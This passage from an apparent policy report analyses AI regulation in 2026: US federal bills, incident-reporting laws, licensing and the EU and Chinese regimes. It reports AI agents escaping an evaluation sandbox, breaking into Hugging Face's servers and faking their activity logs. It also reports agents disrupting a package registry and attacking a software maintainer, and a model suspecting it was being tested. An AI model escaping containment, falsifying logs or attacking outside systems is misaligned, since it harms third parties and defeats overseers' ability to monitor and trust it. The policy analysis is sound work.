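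In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois laws as "federalized". Brad Carson, the president of ARI, complained that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a federal maximum. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

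Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the bill closely follows SB 53. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a frontier AI framework, which is almost exactly California's wording. As in SB 53, a catastrophic risk means at least $1 billion of damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident. The bill also restores the independent audits that California's legislators removed.

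Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The same number then appeared in SB 1047, SB 53 and now the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican sponsors, even though Trump repealed the order in 2025. This reuse is good evidence of policy feedback, because nothing about the number itself makes it the natural choice. The FRONTIER Act would at least let officials raise the threshold without returning to Congress.

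| Proposal | Status | Federal testing centre | Power to order changes | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Draft, June 2026 | Puts it into law | Fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (Obernolte) | Approved by the House Science Committee, June | Puts it into law, with $20 million a year | None reported | None reported |
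| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Introduced in July and sent to two committees | Creates a separate office in the Commerce Department | Officials can suspend or restrict a model in an emergency | Blocks new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Cantwell framework | Principles without legislative text, October | Has its parent agency set standards; Cantwell also backs a separate bill for the centre | Undecided | No position reported |
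| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Outline, November | Not mentioned in the announcement | Emergency power to stop dangerous models | Lets states go further |

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for a measure to put the testing centre into law but postponed deciding its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte proposed raising its annual funding from $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. A statute would protect the centre from a president who wanted to close it, but Congress could still leave it with too few staff to do its job.

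The FRONTIER Act goes furthest in specifying what officials could order. The commerce secretary could restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and for a renewable 90 days after a full written finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections when a government letter forced it to withdraw Fable in June. The Act's summary describes these orders as the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter cited a different danger, diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a secretary might still be able to send a similar letter.

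A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run much of this system. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing the private organisations that would assess the largest developers. It would make sense to give this work to the existing testing centre, which has staff who already know how to test models.

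Senator Maria Cantwell's plan relies more on the government's own expertise. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, would set safety standards. The government and outside groups would then test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill under which the centre would develop only voluntary testing standards. Her shift suggests that legislators who support a weak testing body can later support strengthening it, although the summer's incidents probably influenced her more than the centre's work did.

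The November outline of the SAFE AI Act differs most from the Obernolte and Trahan bills in its treatment of state law. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, call it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Allowing stricter state laws makes it harder to win industry support for the bill, but it would leave room for the stronger law that California is preparing.

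None of these proposals is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will control the committees in the next Congress, and Cantwell is the likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. To pass a law, they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

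Which rules apply could therefore depend on whether California or Congress acts first in 2027. The summary of the FRONTIER Act refers to "new" state obligations but also names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets, so it is unclear whether existing laws would survive. If they did, California could protect its plan for compulsory testing by passing it before Congress acted. The state's emergency shutdown power might survive regardless of who acted first, because the clause covers only transparency, audits and incident reports. The SAFE AI Act would let California pass both measures at any time.

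## What does AI incident reporting need in order to shape later rules?

California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, as do later laws in New York and Illinois. California's reporting requirement had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's servers. State officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

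### How an incident gets onto the record

Two public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on events that are already publicly known, so they are unlikely to include a failure that a company notices and quietly fixes. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two define incidents differently. The database accepts alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD requires actual harm.

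Under the legal systems, developers must report directly to a public body.

| System | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Anyone, to a public database | None |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | The OECD collects news reports | None |
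| SB 53 (California) | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Developers, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | The same four kinds | Developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Developers, to the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; five days for serious cyber breaches under the voluntary code of practice |

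SB 53 counts four kinds of event as incidents. The first two, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm that reaches the law's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if no one is hurt, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

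In California, developers and members of the public file incident reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A developer must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. California publishes an annual summary, but its law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires officials to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

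### Why more incidents need not mean more danger

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent, according to figures cited by Schwab and colleagues. This does not show that AI became more dangerous to use. Incidents per use fell by about 22 per cent if use doubled, but rose by about 24 per cent if use grew by only a quarter. The count may also have risen because journalists became more interested in AI failures or volunteers submitted more of them.

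The right measure of use is hard to find because a short conversation with a chatbot and a day's unsupervised work by an agent create very different opportunities for harm, and developers hold most of the data on both. It is also unclear what should count as one incident. The database recorded a single incident when thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. It also recorded a single incident when one agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work.

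The UK institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions across ten evaluation runs is more informative because it includes the number of runs. But it gives a rate only if those ten were all the runs of that kind, not just the ones where something went wrong.

### What the law required in July

Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's models had entered, announced the breach on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to an OpenAI test. OpenAI then disclosed that the models had escaped during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute had also announced containment failures.

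At a hearing in the California legislature on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category came closer to applying, because outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes tests designed to produce deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not seem to cover it, although KQED reports that it does. Even without the exclusion, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

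OpenAI did report the incident to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the research institute LawAI, explains why it was unclear whether OpenAI had to. Of the harms the Act lists, only serious harm to property plausibly fitted, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

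It was also uncertain whether the Act covered the breach, because it applies to models on the EU market and OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had a firmer reason to report the involvement of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI adds that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents disrupted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

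The same incident therefore led to an official report in the EU but not in California, although both had a reporting law. How each authority defined an incident probably explains much of the difference, though OpenAI's decision to sign the European code may also have mattered.

The public learned what had happened from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside researchers OpenAI let in, not through either law. The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or investigation had worked. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a separate incident in May, undisclosed by the company, in which agents hijacked a German website.

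### How early definitions limit what regulators see

The gap in the EU definition of a serious incident comes from the order in which legislators wrote the AI Act. They first designed the Act for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software for sorting job applications, and wrote the definition for those systems. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they added a section on general-purpose models and reused the definition without adapting it. If they had started with general-purpose models, they might well have listed cyberattacks by a model. The Commission's guidelines have partly closed the gap, so the early definition made reporting uncertain but not impossible.

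One state's reporting definition can spread to another, as New York's RAISE Act shows. An earlier version of the act tied reporting to harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, adopted California's definition instead. The OpenAI incident happened four months later. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Unless legislators amend it before then, it will use a definition that California officials have already found does not cover the OpenAI incident, the best-known AI incident of 2026.

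*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared SB 53 with the EU Act and found that they classify harms differently. The EU Act counts breaches of fundamental rights law, which SB 53 leaves out, but lacks SB 53's separate category for catastrophic risk. Officials could not simply combine the two sets of reports to see whether a problem was growing.

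Neither law requires developers to report near misses. Under the EU's code of practice, regulators may learn of a near miss from a report on a serious incident, but possibly not until 60 days after the developer has resolved that incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers, who are best placed to see a danger before it causes harm, have the least incentive to report it.

The laws also lack a way to count related smaller incidents together. Suppose the same fault led a model to carry out twelve cyberattacks, each causing $100 million of damage and no injuries. The total would be $1.2 billion, but no single attack would reach SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm. Other harms can't be traced to a single event. OpenAI has disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and it is unclear how to report this under a law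 that requires the date of an incident.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that governments should agree on harm categories and arrange access to data before they write reporting triggers. They warn that the rules may otherwise be "formally complete but operationally unimplementable". California's experience fits this warning, since the state had a portal and a deadline before it had a definition that covered an escaped model. But the argument rests on an analysis of ten incidents that other assessors might have judged differently. Governments may also need some experience of incidents to learn which categories they lack.

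Sidhu and colleagues observe that a classification based on the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other", but that constantly revising the categories would make it impossible to compare one year with another. Detailed records reduce this problem because officials can reclassify old cases when they learn what matters. The short and plain descriptions that California and New York require would be much less useful for this. LawAI recommends also requiring developers to preserve the evidence of an incident for five years.

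### The case for starting with reporting

A reporting duty is easy to set up. California gave the work to an existing emergency office and created an online form, whereas a licensing authority would have needed people able to judge applications. Incident records would also be useful whatever the state built next, since testers, licensing officials and courts all need them. A reporting law can also ease a dilemma that Singer and colleagues describe in *Trust but Verify*, in which acting too soon may entrench a bad policy but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

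Information about the July incident changed policy. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the governor's September order to alarm over such incidents. The order asked for a new definition of reportable incidents that would cover a loss of control like OpenAI's. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. The July incident is good evidence that incidents can shape later rules, but it offers little support for California's reporting law, because none of this information came through the state's reporting system.

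Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes the bill would have covered the incident if Newsom had not vetoed it. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's annual outside audits might have given the state another way to learn about weak safeguards.

### Under-reporting and harms that come too late

Developers might not report incidents. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee in California's lower house, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and the state would have to find out about an incident before it could impose the penalty.

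Disclosure can do a company much more harm. California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident and sued it on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The suit also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI might not have been able to stay silent for long. But a developer whose models had done something similar unnoticed would have reason to fear being investigated and sued if it disclosed the incident.

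Aviation made pilots less afraid to report mistakes by keeping their reports confidential and waiving some penalties. LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour in Europe, where the code of practice already says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A broad waiver would be harder to justify for AI developers than for pilots, because a pilot usually shares the danger of a mistake, while a company may expose strangers to a risk to release a product sooner. A narrower rule could prevent a report from being used as evidence against the company but leave the company liable for the harm.

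A developer also can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. If the law penalises only a failure to report known incidents, a company can lower its risk of a penalty by looking less carefully. LawAI therefore wants the law to require developers to maintain reasonable means of detecting incidents. It sees the same weakness in the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to California every three months, because a developer can reduce what it has to disclose by assessing less.

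The most serious objection is that some harms may be too large or too rare to learn from afterwards. Air safety improved through thousands of reports about small mistakes, most of which hurt nobody. If a law requires reports only after a death or $1 billion of damage, the first useful report may come only after a disaster. SB 53's ordinary 15-day deadline could also be too long if a model were still attacking other systems.

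Reporting can start earlier if the trigger is an event rather than its consequences. Under international health rules, for example, governments must notify the World Health Organization of any smallpox case without first assessing how serious it is. LawAI proposes a list of such events for AI, including theft of unreleased model weights, a model getting round its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. Developers could apply this list more easily than a test of whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. The proposal would also require them to report near misses that they judged important to public safety.

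Somebody must then be able to act on the reports. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no authority to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, or to pass an incident report to other developers exposed to the same failure. A warning could therefore stay within one company, as United's did before the TWA crash in 1974. LawAI recommends letting the office compel records and testimony, hire outside experts and send confidential alerts. These powers would make reporting more useful, but the state would need much of the technical expertise that it was supposed to be able to postpone building by starting with a reporting law.

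LawAI would also let the office add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. Adding one now requires the legislature to amend the definition. With the change, California could start with an imperfect list and correct it within months of an unexpected failure, so the first definition would matter much less.

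## What happens when legal duties come before the means to check them?

People proposed licences for AI well before anyone knew how to judge whether a model was safe enough to release. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, testified to the US Senate in favour of licensing. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law requiring licences, but Congress never passed one. The European Union and China imposed other legal duties on AI developers before settling how to check compliance, and their experience comes closest to testing what happens when law comes first.

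### The case for licensing early

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out the first full argument for licensing frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, and copies can spread beyond anyone's control. A licence can stop a release before it does harm, while a fine comes afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a licence for wide deployment and possibly a second one for development, since a model could be stolen before its release or used inside the company. They compared the second licence to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before test flights in the United States.

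The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face strengthens the case for the second licence, because a deployment licence alone would not have covered the internal research model that was mainly responsible.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to prepare for licensing by first investing in standards, evaluation methods and expert staff. They did not want licensing to start at once because they thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that rules made too early could become hard to change.

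Carpenter and Ezell give a better reason to license before the tests are good. They point out that a regulator's ability to set rules for testing depends heavily on its power to refuse approval. A company that needs permission will run the tests the regulator asks for, usually more than it would have chosen to run. It also has a reason to behave well if it expects to seek approval for more products later. On this view, licensing helps to produce evidence that a testing institute without such powers can only request.

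### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell also listed the conditions that drug regulators rely on, and concluded in 2024 that AI did not yet meet several of them, though they expected that some could be met later. The table shows the evidence since then on each of their main conditions.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule | Partly met, because a model's behaviour also depends on later changes and on its safeguards |
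| An identifiable developer | A sponsor that applies for approval | Mostly met, except for altered copies of open models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Trials that look for known kinds of harm | Met for some abilities, unmet for the likelihood of harm |
| Visible testing | Registered trials | Partly met, mostly by invitation |
| Visible development | Few ways to sell an unregistered drug | Partly met, because large training runs are easier to detect than what happens inside a company |

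The difficulty of defining the product came up in June 2026, when Anthropic had to add a separate classifier to get Fable back on the market. A licence for the model alone would not have covered this change, but one that included the safeguards might need a new decision every time a company adjusted a filter.

Measuring the risk is a bigger problem. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none suffers liver failure. Statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, if the trial patients resemble later users. For a model that passes 3,000 tests, the same calculation works only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. That assumption is hard to make about a model that often suspects it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did.

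Tests of ability are more developed. The UK institute's Zero Energy range showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network, but not how often criminals would get past the model's safeguards or how much damage they would do. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to such events. They add that testers look for harms people have already imagined and so can miss others, much as bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

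Outsiders can see more of developers' testing than they could in 2024, but far less than banking regulators see of banks. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, while Anthropic has given six METR staff employee-like access. Data-centre operators can probably detect a large training run, but they would not have noticed the irregular activity that OpenAI detected during its tests in May 2026.

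A licensing office that opened today could therefore establish who had made a model and which tests they had run, but often not what a good result meant. The early vaccine licences had a similar weakness, but they did let inspectors into the factory. Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license a developer instead of each model. The licence could cover things inspectors can already check, such as how securely a company stores its models and whether its test environments are cut off from the internet. It would show little about whether a particular model was safe, but it might have prevented some of the escapes of 2026.

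### Delay and capture

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against licensing. It responds to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who had said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Slow drug approvals have led to deaths, and the essay argues that delaying AI could do more harm because a general-purpose model is useful across the whole economy. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months.

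The last comparison rules out a review as long as the FDA's, but not every review. The 30 days that President Trump's June order allows the government would be 7 to 10 per cent of such a model's life. A greater worry is that reviews could get longer, since officials are blamed more often for approving a dangerous product than for approving a good one late. A fixed time limit would prevent this, but an office with too few staff might then let models through without reviewing them, as could happen with drugs under the 1938 law.

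Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a particular danger for an early licensing law. Anderljung and colleagues warn that an agency without enough expertise is more easily captured, because it depends on companies to explain their products. An agency is likely to have the least expertise in its first years. Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, since they can afford lawyers and compliance teams more easily than a start-up can. The paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could all afford a licence. The paper proposed subsidies for smaller organisations and a waiting period before officials could take jobs at companies they had regulated. Requiring licences only for the most expensive models would also help start-ups, because few of them train such models.

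Another objection applies mainly in the United States. The essay argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts would have to decide whether that argument applies to a test for, say, hacking ability.

### Europe sets its dates

The EU lets developers release general-purpose models without a licence, but they must meet the duties in the AI Act and can be fined if they do not. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages.

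| Part of the Act | When duties start | When the means arrived |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Code of practice in July 2025; expert panel in June 2026; enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | Standards requested in 2023 and still unfinished when the EU postponed the duties |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 | The same |

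For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art" without naming particular tests. This wording avoids tying the law to tests that will become outdated as models improve. Independent experts worked out the details in a code of practice, with about a thousand participants. They finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the duties began. Most leading developers signed the code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

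For the next year, developers had duties that the Commission had no power to enforce. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that the Commission was relying on alerts from a panel of independent scientists to investigate possible violations. But scientists were still applying to join the panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), ten months after the duties began.

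High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in surgery. The EU used its normal approach to product safety for these systems. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators define the essential requirements and leave standards bodies and industry experts to turn them into technical specifications. A company that follows an official standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. Without a standard, the company still has the duty but must work out for itself how to meet it.

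The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these specifications in 2023, before legislators had agreed the final text of the Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the standards were still not ready in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. A Commission spokesman had ruled out any pause in July 2025.

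The Commission wanted the duties to start only once companies had the means to comply. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the duties would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and to systems in products after twelve months. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which at least stops companies from delaying the law by working slowly on the standards they help write. LawAI has also proposed a conditional start, with a rule taking effect once AI can check compliance cheaply and accurately, but it acknowledges that an official who disliked the rule could delay certifying that the condition had been met.

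The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design, an arrangement known as grandfathering. The delay therefore gave companies 16 more months to release exempt products.

### Did the deadline build capacity, or did the shortage break it?

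The postponement had other reasons besides the missing standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the Omnibus as a response to a report on Europe's competitiveness, with a target of cutting administrative burdens by 25 per cent for all businesses and 35 per cent for smaller ones. Companies had also lobbied for a delay. If the standards had been ready, the Commission might still have looked for other ways to lighten the law.

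The EU postponed the duties that depended on unfinished standards. It kept the duties on general-purpose models and, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. A general wish to deregulate does not explain why the EU postponed some duties and kept others. Lobbying may also have contributed, since few European companies develop frontier models and they had more to lose from the high-risk rules than from the general-purpose ones.

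The deadline seems to have helped more with general-purpose models. The Commission appointed its scientists two months before it gained enforcement powers. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which sets out how the Commission obtains access to a model and how a company can answer its findings, took effect eight days after those powers did. This close timing suggests that officials were working to the date. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff shortly before enforcement began, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Britain's institute had recruited more than 100 technical staff without such a law, so a legal deadline is not the only way to build a team.

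The same Act called for both the code of practice and the high-risk standards, but the conditions for writing them differed. The code's drafters could start from safety frameworks that leading developers had already published, and had only a few companies to deal with. The standards had to suit products from exam software to surgical robots, and the standards bodies work by consensus among many national members. A deadline probably works better when people already know roughly how to do the job and the authority setting the date can control the work.

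Postponing a duty can also postpone the capacity that was supposed to come with it. The Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Officials could have learned from these sandboxes during the extra time before the duties began. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also warns that the delay may not help companies that make AI agents, because the coming standards leave out some of the risks that agents pose.

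### Can a product law reach a model that nobody sells?

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, sending requests for information to more than 30 AI providers by the end of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that one question was whether companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's escapes, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests in October.

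*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales.

The companies have a possible defence, because the Act exempts research. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the EU's requests, traces this defence to three definitions. The definition of a "general-purpose AI model" excludes one used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, and "placing on the market" means first making it available for distribution or use in the EU. Together, these definitions could mean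 that the duties never apply to a model that its developer keeps to itself.

The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading is easier to defend for a model that eventually goes on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved in the Hugging Face breach. Bloomberg's sources suggested a related argument, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

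*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even a model its developer never releases. The Act's preamble gives this some support. It excludes a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are not affected. A research model that helps build the next commercial one might not qualify.

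Even if the Commission wins the argument, its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market would not affect a model that has never been there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and was using another. He suggested that regulators could instead require safeguards, such as restricting internet access until the company had fixed the problem.

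The EU's early choice of product law explains much of this difficulty. Legislators built the Act around a category they had used for machinery and toys, and toys do little harm before they leave the factory. They kept that category when they added general-purpose models, as they did the definition of a serious incident. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient powers and mainly needs political backing, resources and expertise. If he is right, the early law has left Europe with an ordinary staffing problem, but the courts may not agree that the powers are sufficient.

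### China reuses its registry

China's first major duties on algorithms covered recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a user, rather than frontier models. From March 2022, companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people had to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Within ten working days of launching a service, a company had to submit details of its algorithm and a security self-assessment. In August 2022 the CAC published the first 30 entries, which included algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

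This was a notification system, since a company could launch first and file afterwards. In January 2023 the government extended it to deep synthesis, which includes AI-generated faces and voices. Interim measures on generative AI followed that August, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. They required public services of the same kind to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, the system has become close to licensing, because companies now also have to complete a separate filing for a generative AI model before offering it to the public, and officials put questions to the model themselves. Companies had completed filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

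The detailed tests came after the legal duty, in February 2024, when a national standards committee published requirements listing 31 risks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. The requirements became the basis of a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

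Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, described the registry in 2023 as a tool that Chinese regulators could reuse in later rules. The wording of the rules supports this. The test of whether a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people appeared in security rules for internet services in 2018, then in the registry rules of 2022 and the generative AI measures of 2023. For each new rule, regulators could rely on existing forms, staff and definitions. But the CAC had a leading role in all of them, and an agency responsible for controlling online content might have built a similar system whichever rule came first.

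The original purpose still influences what officials test. The first group of risks in the 2024 requirements concerns content that violates "core socialist values", and many of the others concern discrimination, commercial wrongdoing or individual rights. A model could pass these tests easily and still be good at breaking into computer networks. China has since paid more attention to such dangers. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 discussed the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control, and in February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched a joint body as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. These additions are examples of layering. Neither replaced the filing system or made its tests measure dangerous abilities.

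### Two early laws compared

China specified how to meet its early duties faster than the EU did. Its standards committee published test requirements about six months after the generative AI measures took effect, while the European bodies had not finished the high-risk standards three years after the Commission asked for them. The Chinese requirements covered one kind of service, and officials could use their own judgement in the meantime. In the EU, companies can challenge decisions in court, so vague duties are riskier for everyone. The drawback of China's faster approach is that companies have little protection from officials who interpret the rules strictly.

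Both early laws gave officials procedures or powers they could use when the technology changed. Chinese regulators already had a filing system when chatbots arrived. After the escapes of 2026, the Commission could demand documents under an existing law, whereas British ministers had to ask Parliament for powers.

The EU's AI Act and China's generative AI measures were not designed for accidents inside a laboratory. Both exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. Closing that gap in the EU may take a court ruling or an amendment that both Parliament and the member states accept. The Omnibus took eight months even with a deadline approaching. The CAC and the other ministries that issued the Chinese measures could revise them without going to the legislature.

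## Would liability be a better first step?

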